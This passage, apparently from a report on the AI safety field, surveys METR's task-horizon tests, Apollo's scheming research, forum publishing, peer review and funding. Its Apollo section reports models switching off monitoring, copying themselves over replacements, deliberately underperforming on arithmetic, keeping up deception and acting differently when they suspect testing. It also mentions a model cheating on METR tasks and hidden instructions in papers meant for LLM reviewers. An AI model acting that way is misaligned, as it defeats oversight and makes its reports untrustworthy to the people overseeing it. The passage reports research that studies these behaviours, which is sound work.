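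Cheating soon made the problem worse, because GPT-5.6 Sol often got its results in ways METR did not accept. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said none of these numbers was a robust measurement.

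Outside analysts have more confidence in the trend than in the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

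In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. For most tasks in the new collection, the time a person would need is an estimate.

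The models did worse on tasks where no program could check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design tests for its own researchers to use, and that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", and that a year earlier every model had been clearly below that bar.

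*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. This is a strong argument against using the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers, but a weaker one against METR's measurements, because METR had said that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs and suit a newcomer with no knowledge of the project. Naam also used another index to estimate what METR would have found for recent models, which adds a source of error.

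### Apollo's tests for scheming

METR mostly measures what models can do, while Apollo Research became known for studying whether models would deceive the people in charge of them. Apollo calls it *scheming* when an AI system secretly pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend.

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo tested six models in six kinds of invented situation. In a typical one, the model receives a goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and some files to work with. In the files, it reads that its developers want something else or plan to replace it. It can act on this, for instance by changing a settings file that controls how people monitor it.

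Five of the models schemed in at least one situation: OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o did not. The most drastic actions were rare. o1 tried to switch off its monitoring in about 5% of runs and to copy itself over its replacement in about 2%. But once it had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions.

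In another test, on arithmetic, the models read that developers would remove their mathematical ability if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when it had a reason to do well, and 34% when it had a reason to do badly.

Many of the prompts told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, and the files made the conflict obvious. The study therefore established that these models could scheme when the situation encouraged it, as the word "capable" in its title accurately conveyed. It did not estimate how often they would do so in ordinary use.

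Apollo then worked with OpenAI to reduce the behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the two organizations studied *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts information that matters to the people it works for. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini rules against such actions and trained the models to reason about the rules before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

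The models may not have become that much more honest. After the training, they mentioned more often that someone might be testing them. When the researchers altered the models' reasoning, models that believed they were being tested took fewer covert actions, and those that believed they weren't took more. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

### The comparison with ape-language research

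In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees and reported that some of them formed sentences. A chimpanzee named Washoe supposedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Herbert Terrace had hoped to confirm such results with a chimpanzee called Nim. In 1979, after studying video recordings, he concluded that Nim mostly copied signs his teachers had just made, and funding for the field soon collapsed.

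Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on scheming could go the same way. They say it relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and has weak theory. They also think that words such as "pretends" and "wants" assume what the experiments are supposed to show. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they add that most of the claims come from "a small set of overlapping authors" who already expected very powerful AI soon. Consistent with this, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists seven papers on tests for scheming that year, compared with 57 on attacking models to see what they do.

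The criticism fits the TaskRabbit story well, since a person had a larger part in it than most readers knew. It fits Apollo's arithmetic test less well, because Apollo included a control by having the same model answer the same kind of question under opposite incentives. Unlike Terrace, AI researchers can also run an experiment hundreds of times, change one sentence in the prompt and let others read every word of the model's output.

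Researchers who study scheming also reply that a model that switches off its monitoring is dangerous whether or not it "wants" anything. This addresses the objection to the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the behaviour would occur without a prompt that invites it. Real incidents are better evidence on that question than invented ones. METR has begun to collect such evidence with a short investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

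### How independent the testers are

METR and Apollo can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication. In return, METR could read the model's raw reasoning and use a "railfree" version. Access to reasoning had also helped METR test GPT-5 the year before, when it found many cases of cheating by having another AI system review the model's reasoning.

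The testers also have to trust what companies tell them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading. If those answers had been wrong, METR might not have been able to tell.

The most serious conflict so far arose over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigation behind Cotra's argument about Anthropic's threshold. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing but cannot check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR says much of that evidence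 has several plausible interpretations. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

Frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, have also given METR free use of their models for its research. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if nobody asks for a favourable result. But METR published the GPT-5.6 Sol figures with a statement that they were not reliable, which made them of little use to OpenAI as advertising.

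In 2026 METR also reviewed the systems OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, so its work now extends beyond testing models before release. The new rules may strengthen the position of outside testers. The EU's code asks developers to use independent evaluators in many cases, though it allows exceptions. California requires large developers only to disclose the extent to which they used outside testers, and a company that used none can comply by saying so.

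## Where the work is published and who checks it

Most researchers at small organizations can post a result online the day they finish it, without needing a company's approval. They have often posted on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where readers judge research after it appears. METR, however, needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the two forums work

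Anyone can write for LessWrong. Moderators check a newcomer's first contribution, according to *From paperclips to bombs*, and readers then vote posts and comments up or down. Established users' votes count for more. Readers can vote separately on whether they value a comment and whether they agree with it, and only the first vote affects the writer's reputation score. A good argument can therefore do well even if most readers reject its conclusion. The EA Forum, used by effective altruists, later copied the system.

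The Alignment Forum opened in 2018. The LessWrong team runs it, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. The forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the membership in 2021 at between 50 and 100. Members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. To become a member, a person usually needs several existing members to be excited about their work already, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

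That year, a researcher who had co-written a long review of interpretability papers complained, in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, of being turned down for membership after a long and opaque process. The review was on the Alignment Forum, but the researcher could not answer comments there. An administrator replied that this was a bug, and that the team chose whom to invite instead of answering applications. Almost every researcher the team had consulted before the launch had refused to take part in an open forum. The complainant answered that getting a safety paper into an AI conference and discussing it there had been easier than getting a post onto the Alignment Forum.

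By August 2021, non-members could submit posts directly to the AI Alignment Forum. They now receive a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if the post is rejected. The post appears on LessWrong while they wait.

The Alignment Forum also influences what newcomers read by recommending four introductory series, one by MIRI researchers, one by Paul Christiano and two by people who worked at DeepMind. A reader who followed this advice in late 2021 found MIRI's series a confusing place to start and didn't know there was anything else important to read. Another reader pointed out that the list included nothing on interpretability.

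### What happened to one post

In August 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist posted "interpreting GPT: the logit lens" on LessWrong. GPT-2 converts its internal activity into probabilities for the next word only after its last layer. Nostalgebraist applied the same conversion after each earlier layer, to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. The predictions from early layers were often nonsense, but in later layers they gradually came to resemble the final one.

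The logit lens didn't work equally well on other models. In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a link to further experiments, in which some models needed a different conversion. Two years later, Nora Belrose of EleutherAI and colleagues reported that it gave implausible predictions for several models and was biased even on GPT-2. They proposed a "tuned lens", which learns a separate correction for each layer.

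By then the logit lens was a common tool. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who cite the post under its author's pseudonym, describe the technique as widely used in mechanistic interpretability. They also cite three works that criticize it for giving a largely incomplete account of what causes a model's output. The post, which no journal had reviewed, received serious scrutiny, as few posts do, though much of it came years later and in academic papers.

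### The yearly review

Every winter, LessWrong users review the previous year's posts, a process the site compares to peer review. They nominate posts for two weeks, write reviews for the next four, and spend the last two voting on posts that received at least one review. Each voter has a limited budget, and strong votes use up disproportionately more of it than weak ones.

*Voting results for the 2024 Review* gives the following figures, which cover all subjects on LessWrong and not only AI:

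| Stage | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% |
| At least one review and a positive vote | 196 | 4.1% |
| Chosen for the "Best of LessWrong" | 50 | 1.0% |

Reviews came from 94 people, and 363 people voted, though only 135 of them cast six or more votes. Established users' votes again counted for more. In the discussion of *Are we full of bullshit?*, a reader worried that very active users gain extra influence because only they have read enough posts to use their whole voting budget. The organizers say they argue every year about whether the review is worth the time. Raemon, who helps run it, asked even busy people to spend about half an hour on nominations, and let them nominate papers from elsewhere on the internet.

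Participants in the review consider whether a post still affects anyone's thinking a year later, which journals seldom do. But a mistake may have circulated for a year before the review, and no one is required to check a proof or repeat an experiment.

### Why researchers avoided journals

The Alignment Forum's founders thought that a website could do a journal's job faster by publishing work immediately and letting many readers judge its quality. Speed matters even more to people who expect very powerful AI soon. Jacob Hilton, who runs ARC, told Transformer that someone who expects such AI within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing."

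Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, recalled asking safety researchers outside universities why they did not submit to machine learning venues. They gave him three main answers:

- The people they wanted to talk to were already working with them.
- They did not know how to write machine learning papers.
- They were busy with other things, and nobody wanted to do it.

Krueger suggested that funders should pay only for work that outsiders could read and judge. He added, in what he called a cynical view, that leaving work unpublished builds a "moat", because newcomers have to approach the people who already know the subject and more skilled rivals are less likely to show that the work is wrong.

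Commenters objected to the moat theory, arguing that anyone can read a forum post for free and that researchers who don't publish formally are more likely to lose credit for their ideas. One thought it much more plausible that people exaggerate how much effort academic writing takes because they find it boring. Krueger said he was describing incentives and wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. He edited the post to make this clearer, and added that academic standards are more than "hoops".

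The better objection was that writing papers takes time away from research. A researcher who writes about neuroscience and AI estimated that writing conference papers could cut the useful work on some projects by half or more. He said he had reached far more neuroscientists through blog posts and emails than he would have through journals. Another commenter replied that the researcher was unusually energetic about contacting outsiders, and that reviewers would quickly reject much of what others considered progress because it had already been done. The complaints from university language researchers about rediscovered methods support the second point.

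Academic credit also matters less to people who get their money and status from within the AI safety community, and one participant in the discussion noted that they have little reason to write for anyone else. Krueger's three answers don't include the danger that publishing could speed up AI development. He was giving a stylized account of a few conversations, so the omission doesn't show that the concern was rare. But ordinary inconvenience evidently kept some research out of journals.

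### Keeping results secret

In November 2018 Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new findings private unless someone specifically decided to release them. He feared that a better understanding of intelligent systems would also help people build dangerous ones. He also wanted researchers to think without asking whether each idea would be safe to publish, and to spend less time explaining their work to outsiders. The policy allowed exceptions, and MIRI published its *Embedded Agency* series on the theory of agents that same autumn.

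Much of MIRI's secret research belonged to the engineering-heavy programme that its leaders judged a failure in 2020. MIRI released little of this work, so outsiders cannot learn much from the failure, and another group could repeat it without knowing.

Conjecture, a London startup founded by former EleutherAI members, published its own rules for sharing information in July 2022. The rules set three levels: secret, for named individuals; private, for a defined group; and public. There is little sign that other organizations adopted them. Conjecture still released some of its research, including an early report on sparse autoencoders that Lee Sharkey and two colleagues posted in December 2022. Sparse autoencoders soon became one of the most popular tools in interpretability. Sharkey later left and helped to found Apollo Research. Conjecture turned to a different approach to building AI, and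 its chief executive, Connor Leahy, began campaigning for limits on AI development.

Frontier companies withhold research too, often for commercial reasons. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company or nonprofit has withheld a result because it is dangerous, because it is embarrassing or because the experiment failed.

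*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding disputed cases. These are meant to make research easier to check while protecting hazardous or commercially sensitive details.

### The community as outsiders described it

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined these habits in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which the journal First Monday published in 2024. They wanted to know how a community of people with shared values produces knowledge and keeps itself going. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, lists the four "sites" they analysed:

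- online forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- safety research
- prize competitions, a category that would include ARC's contest

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening. People like this work in companies, universities and policy organizations, so the community's ideas keep reaching new audiences.

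The study is good evidence of how ideas travel, but it describes only one community. It doesn't measure how much a forum or prize changed anyone's beliefs, or compare AI safety with other young fields, which may also have close friendships and prizes. It could easily miss a student who read the same books and lost interest. Treating several overlapping groups as one community also makes disagreements, such as the one over publishing, look smaller. The method cannot show whether the community is right about the risks.

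Ahmed is critical of the field. The notes to the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarize her view of it as a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". The First Monday article appeared in a special issue that was also critical of the AI industry's power, as Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* explains. Her criticism is a reason to check the article's interpretation, but the Alignment Forum's own rules confirm that its members largely chose who else could join.

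*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, maps who publishes with whom. Its abstract emphasizes individual researchers with mixed backgrounds who connect universities with companies. This makes the field look less closed than it does from the forums alone, although the sample was chosen deliberately rather than at random.

### What peer review would add

A reviewer from another field might recognize that a method presented as new is ten years old. Writing for such a reader also forces researchers to define their problem, and *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that papers require concrete solutions, which high-level discussion doesn't. Peer review also gives outsiders who cannot judge the research some assurance that an expert has read it.

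Peer review at machine learning conferences is often poor. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, many people are required to do it, and some of them hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML, one of the main conferences, condemned this practice and also banned a countermeasure, hiding instructions in a paper to get a favourable review from a language model. Adam Gleave, who runs the nonprofit FAR.AI, says most people have already seen the important papers online by the time a conference takes place.

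Even careful reviewers rarely repeat a paper's experiments. Navaie looked for independent checks in ten alignment papers on training from human feedback, safety tests, interpretability and robustness. Nine of the papers discussed their limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

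Ten papers are too few to establish how common such checks are. When a sample of *n* papers contains no cases, the upper end of the 95% interval Navaie used is

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84) = 3.84 / 13.84 ≈ 27.8%

Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common, but his result is compatible with more than a quarter of papers having it. He also classified all ten papers himself and was proposing a code of conduct to solve the problem. A new paper cannot cite replications done after its publication, and some checking does happen later, as with the logit lens and the published circuits that other researchers retested. Navaie plans a larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second person to classify them.

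### Conferences, workshops and a new journal

Small organizations have moved closer to academic publishing since 2023. Redwood presented its study of GPT-2 at a conference, and by 2024 ICML had a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. A later reviewer of Krueger's post on LessWrong noted "significant movement in this direction in the past 2 years".

Many researchers post papers on arXiv, a server where academics can find and cite work that has not yet been peer reviewed. Commenters on *Publish or perish* disagreed about how much work it takes to make a forum post acceptable to arXiv's moderators, who had rejected some posts that had been hastily converted into papers.

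The field also has dedicated meetings, such as the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), which followed earlier ones in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego. Its programme committee included people from FAR.AI, Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois. Such meetings bring together researchers who might otherwise never read each other's work. But according to *An alignment journal*, a plan for a new peer-reviewed journal, workshops in general tend to have weak quality filters and don't provide the formal publications academics need for their careers.

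The new journal would pay its reviewers. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer receives $100 plus $20 a page, and twice that for an excellent review. Each week saved before a four-week deadline earns another $100, and writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses earns $300. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review delivered one week early would pay

100 + (20 × 20) + 100 = $600

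An excellent review delivered two weeks early, with the summary, would pay

2 × 500 + 200 + 300 = $1,500

The organizers tried a simpler version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, at a planned cost of about $850 per paper. The first reviews arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. The organizers had expected authors to quarrel with reviewers over the public summaries, but few did. They had not yet paid anyone when they reported this, so the trial provides little evidence about how well payment works. They also admit that outsiders may see paid reviews as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money.

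By the second half of 2026, *The Alignment Journal* had eight senior editors and was inviting selected papers, with plans to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors include people from MIT, Stanford and University College London as well as from small organizations, and Christiano is an adviser. Its parent organization, Principles of Intelligence, also runs the PIBBSS fellowship, and the journal's first-year funding came mainly from a fund for AI safety. The journal therefore depends on the community whose research it is supposed to check, though many of its editors have academic careers outside that community.

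The journal will also review work from only part of the field. It is looking for results whose value doesn't depend on any particular model or dataset, such as theorems, counterexamples and precise conceptual arguments. It will consider rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems, but plans to reject most benchmarks, tests of what models can do, and interpretability findings that come without a theoretical advance. METR's work on time horizons and Redwood's account of one circuit might be rejected before review.

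## How funders steer the choice of problems

Most of the organizations described so far depend on donations, so they need donors who think their research is worth funding. Donors decide whose plans to support, and some also choose the topics, but they seldom tell researchers what to conclude. Donors' influence depends partly on how they give the money.

| Route | Who picks the problem | Example |
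|---|---|---|
| General grant | The organization, after a donor has picked the organization | Open Philanthropy's support for Redwood since 2021 |
| Call for proposals | The donor names topics, and researchers propose projects | Open Philanthropy's call of 2021 |
| Regranting | Individuals to whom a donor has given a budget | The first money for Timaeus |
| Support for training | The programme and its mentors | $23.6 million for MATS |
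| Government programme | Officials, within a political mandate | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Investment in a startup | The founders, who must eventually earn investors a return | $50 million for Goodfire |

A general grant leaves an organization free to change its research direction. Redwood, for example, moved from interpretability to AI control while Open Philanthropy was providing much of its funding. A call for proposals gives the donor much more say over which problems are studied.

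### A call written by a company researcher

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research on deep learning systems that might help with alignment. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years, whether they worked at a university, in a company or alone. But proposals had to fit research directions Open Philanthropy had chosen: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful.

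Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote the third of these calls, *Interpretability*, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published for Open Philanthropy. It described his own approach. He wanted researchers to translate a network's weights into algorithms that people could understand. Their methods had to work on standard networks, offer a plausible path to a complete explanation, and not become exponentially harder as models grew. He preferred a rigorous account of one small part to a looser account of a whole model.

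Researchers also had to avoid assuming what a network computes. This requirement suited the Circuits approach better than the classifiers common in university research, which look for a property the researcher has already named. Olah was open to other ideas, but expected most of the work to resemble Circuits.

Olah also listed specific problems. One was that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, which he had seen in InceptionV1. An auditor can recognize bias if a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, but can't tell what is going on if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. Olah asked whether someone could "unfold" such a network so that each neuron has a single meaning. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do roughly that, although Conjecture, which reported on them a year later, was not among the recipients.

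Open Philanthropy awarded about $15.7 million and listed 23 recipients. All but one were at universities or similar academic institutes, including the five who worked on interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse. Only one of the 23 fell outside the four directions. In this case, a researcher at a frontier company wrote the agenda, a donor funded it and professors carried it out, with little involvement from small independent organizations. The list doesn't show whether the money changed what the professors studied or just let them do more of the same work.

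In 2021, Olah treated deception as one of several questions of special interest. Later calls have been more practical. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* invited researchers to apply for $300,000 to $1 million to develop ways of detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour.

Companies also issue calls for proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees that shared more than $5 million from an industry-backed fund. Their topics were biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. Apollo Research received money for monitors that look for scheming without access to a model's internals. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with public weights. The credits are for Tinker, the company's own service,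 so they are most useful for questions researchers can study with it.

### Donors who let others choose

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to individuals, who give the money away as they see fit. Manifund has run such a programme for AI safety since 2023, and in 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Regrantors can move quickly and know about projects that a large foundation might miss. In July 2023 two Manifund regrantors gave Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, $25,000 to fund six months of work. He used part of the time to release a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, and he now leads research on model transparency at Britain's AI Security Institute.

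The following month, four regrantors, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Kidd of MATS, provided $143,000 to start Timaeus, which MATS alumni had co-founded. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Charities have no shares, but Manifund calculates that a stake bought with that $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, 53 times as much and more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting. A large later grant shows only that another funder liked the organization, and Manifund was raising money when it published these examples.

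Regranting spreads funding decisions among more people, but they may still have similar views. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at frontier AI companies.

Donors have less direct control when they pay for training, but the organizers still have to keep them satisfied. In 2023 a reader worried that too many MATS fellows were working on tests, demonstrations and interpretability because those subjects give quick, clear results. Kidd defended the balance and said that funders' preferences somewhat affected the choice of mentors. He said MATS largely agreed with those preferences but wanted more donors so that it could support more speculative research.

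MATS turned away only about two volunteer mentors for that cohort, so its funders can't have excluded many. The funders may have had more influence on whom MATS approached. MATS now rejects most would-be mentors, so funders' preferences could matter more, although outside advisers also rate the candidates.

### What the grant totals leave out

A dataset compiled in 2026 covers 323 events in the field's history, including grants worth $763.6 million. Philanthropic donors gave about $415 million (54%), governments $339 million and an industry fund $9 million. The largest philanthropic donors were Open Philanthropy ($177 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($144 million), which gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

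The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and governments lead in the dataset's most recent years. But about $255 million of their $339 million is announced budgets. Canada's entry, for example, is a five-year spending plan. Britain accounts for more than two-thirds of the government total. Much of the money also funds governments' own institutes rather than independent researchers.

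The larger problem is that the dataset misses most of what Coefficient, the biggest donor, gave. It has 79 grant entries in all, while Coefficient published more than 200 grants for 2025 alone. In late 2025, Transformer reported that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. That is more than the dataset's total for Coefficient's whole history.

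Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives still higher figures of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building. Transformer may have counted only grants that Coefficient had already published. Coefficient's figures are commitments, some of which it will pay over several years, but this one donor's two-year total of $519 million is more than all the government entries combined. Governments have become major funders, but the evidence doesn't show that they have overtaken philanthropy.

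The dataset has only $1.04 million for interpretability. From this the compiler calculates that the subject receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as its funding would predict:

factor = papers on the topic ÷ (average papers per dollar × dollars for the topic)

The result depends heavily on how the compiler sorted the grants. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, and the dataset puts this money under AI control. But those were the years when Redwood studied GPT-2, developed causal scrubbing and prepared its interpretability residency. Support for training doesn't count towards interpretability either. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* records a grant of $23.6 million over two years, which Open Philanthropy classed as capacity building. (The site marks the entry as having failed a source check.)

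If the 23 recipients of the 2021 call got equal amounts, the five in interpretability received about $3.4 million. If a quarter of the MATS grant supported interpretability, that adds $5.9 million. These rough corrections raise the total from $1.04 million to about $10.4 million and reduce the factor from 37 to less than 4, even without counting any of Redwood's money. Interpretability may still have had more papers per dollar than other subjects, since companies and universities pay for many of its papers, but the gap is probably far smaller than it appears in the dataset.

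The dataset gives evaluations $96.7 million, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, but about two-thirds of this is the budgets of the Canadian and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office, which also do other work. Still, the new government money has favoured testing, which METR and Apollo had helped to establish before most of the institutes existed.

The dataset lists investment in startups separately, at $268.5 million for five companies, because investors expect their money back. Goodfire raised $50 million for interpretability. The other four, which raised 81% of the total, sell security for AI systems or test their security. Businesses will pay to protect their AI products from attack, but it is harder to see who would buy a theory of idealized agents.

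Donors can also be investors. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that some of Coefficient's gains from these investments will pay for mosquito nets.

### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 the field briefly seemed likely to gain a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Between February and August the fund made named grants of $18.7 million to AI safety, and perhaps $32 million in all.

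FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that many grantees would probably never receive the money they were promised. Some who had already received theirs had to give it back. ARC said it would return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

Redwood had received $6.6 million from FTX that July, more than a third of the named total. It also received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year, which put it in a much better position than a small project with one backer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund raised its grants from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, which may have filled some of the gap. There is no sign that a whole line of research disappeared with FTX, but the collapse left researchers more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

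### Did one donor narrow the field?

Coefficient provided roughly three-quarters of the money that the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025. Because its share is so large, its staff's opinions about which research is promising affect almost everyone in the field. Transformer argues that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few places can mistake groupthink for truth, letting a few ideas dominate. It quotes Dan Hendrycks, who blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

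The 2021 call partly supports Hendrycks, since a founder of Anthropic wrote its interpretability section. But MATS cut its share of interpretability work in 2024 while Open Philanthropy was supporting the program, so the donor funded both the expansion and the reduction of that work. Saphra and Wiegreffe gave a simpler explanation, that academics adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" because students need advisers, there is free pizza, and funders need people to fund.

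Researchers also disagree about whether incentives encourage or discourage ambitious research. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that jobs and funding discourage it, and thanked people who had attempted it anyway. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, replied that he was glad ARC had tried its ambitious programme. But he thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field, because it took talented people away from other work and its ambitions made the research worse. A donor who acted on Braun's complaint might therefore fund the kind of work Shlegeris regrets.

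Agent theory may be a case where funders narrowed the range of problems researchers studied. The theorists who left MIRI in 2024 found only small grants, while money for experiments on language models was growing quickly. Donors may have been right that the theory was unlikely to help in time. But when most of the money comes from one organization, a researcher it turns down has few other places to apply.

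The case for the dominant donor is strongest for the early years. Until 2020, nearly all the grants in the dataset came from philanthropy, mostly from Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer, federal agencies in the United States have shown little interest in alignment research. Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley $5.6 million when it opened in 2016, and supported Redwood in its first year. It had also studied how donors helped earlier fields to grow. Without Open Philanthropy, there would probably have been very little safety research, and therefore fewer kinds of it.

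Not all of that early money went to neglected work. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety jumped to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of this was a single grant to OpenAI, which already had famous backers.

Coefficient also supports some of its critics, including Transformer, whose article on insularity is one of the most detailed criticisms of the community Coefficient funds. David Krueger, who urged funders to insist on papers that outsiders could judge, received funding through the 2021 call. Coefficient has also committed $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes much of the data used to follow AI progress. Much of the public information about the field therefore comes from people with the same funder, though none of this shows that Coefficient interferes with their conclusions.

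### Bigger grants and faster decisions

Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and field-building, and committed $352 million in August. It gave Redwood more than $70 million for two years, compared with about $25 million from 2021 to 2023. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads, was the largest AI safety grant it had made.

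Coefficient has also changed how it approves grants. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to Coefficient, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, got $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A grant like that could bring in ideas the field lacks, but it also means that two people's judgement can create a new line of research in less than two weeks.

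Coefficient increasingly looks for gaps itself instead of waiting for proposals. In January 2026, Coefficient closed its AI governance call and moved more staff time to finding problems it considers critical, according to Granted AI, which reproduces the notice. It now tries to find founders for organizations it thinks should exist, especially among people at frontier companies. Coefficient says staff time limits its giving more than money does.

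Other donors have grown too. The figures below are rough, and some money may appear twice because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
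| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $20 million |

The $400 million figure for Coefficient is higher than its own total for 2025, probably because it includes policy work. On these estimates, Coefficient's share falls from about three-quarters to a little over half, although its giving more than doubles. Some other funders have distinct interests. Tallinn wants to restrict AI through measures such as off-switches and certification of data centres, while Macroscopic's interests include the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.

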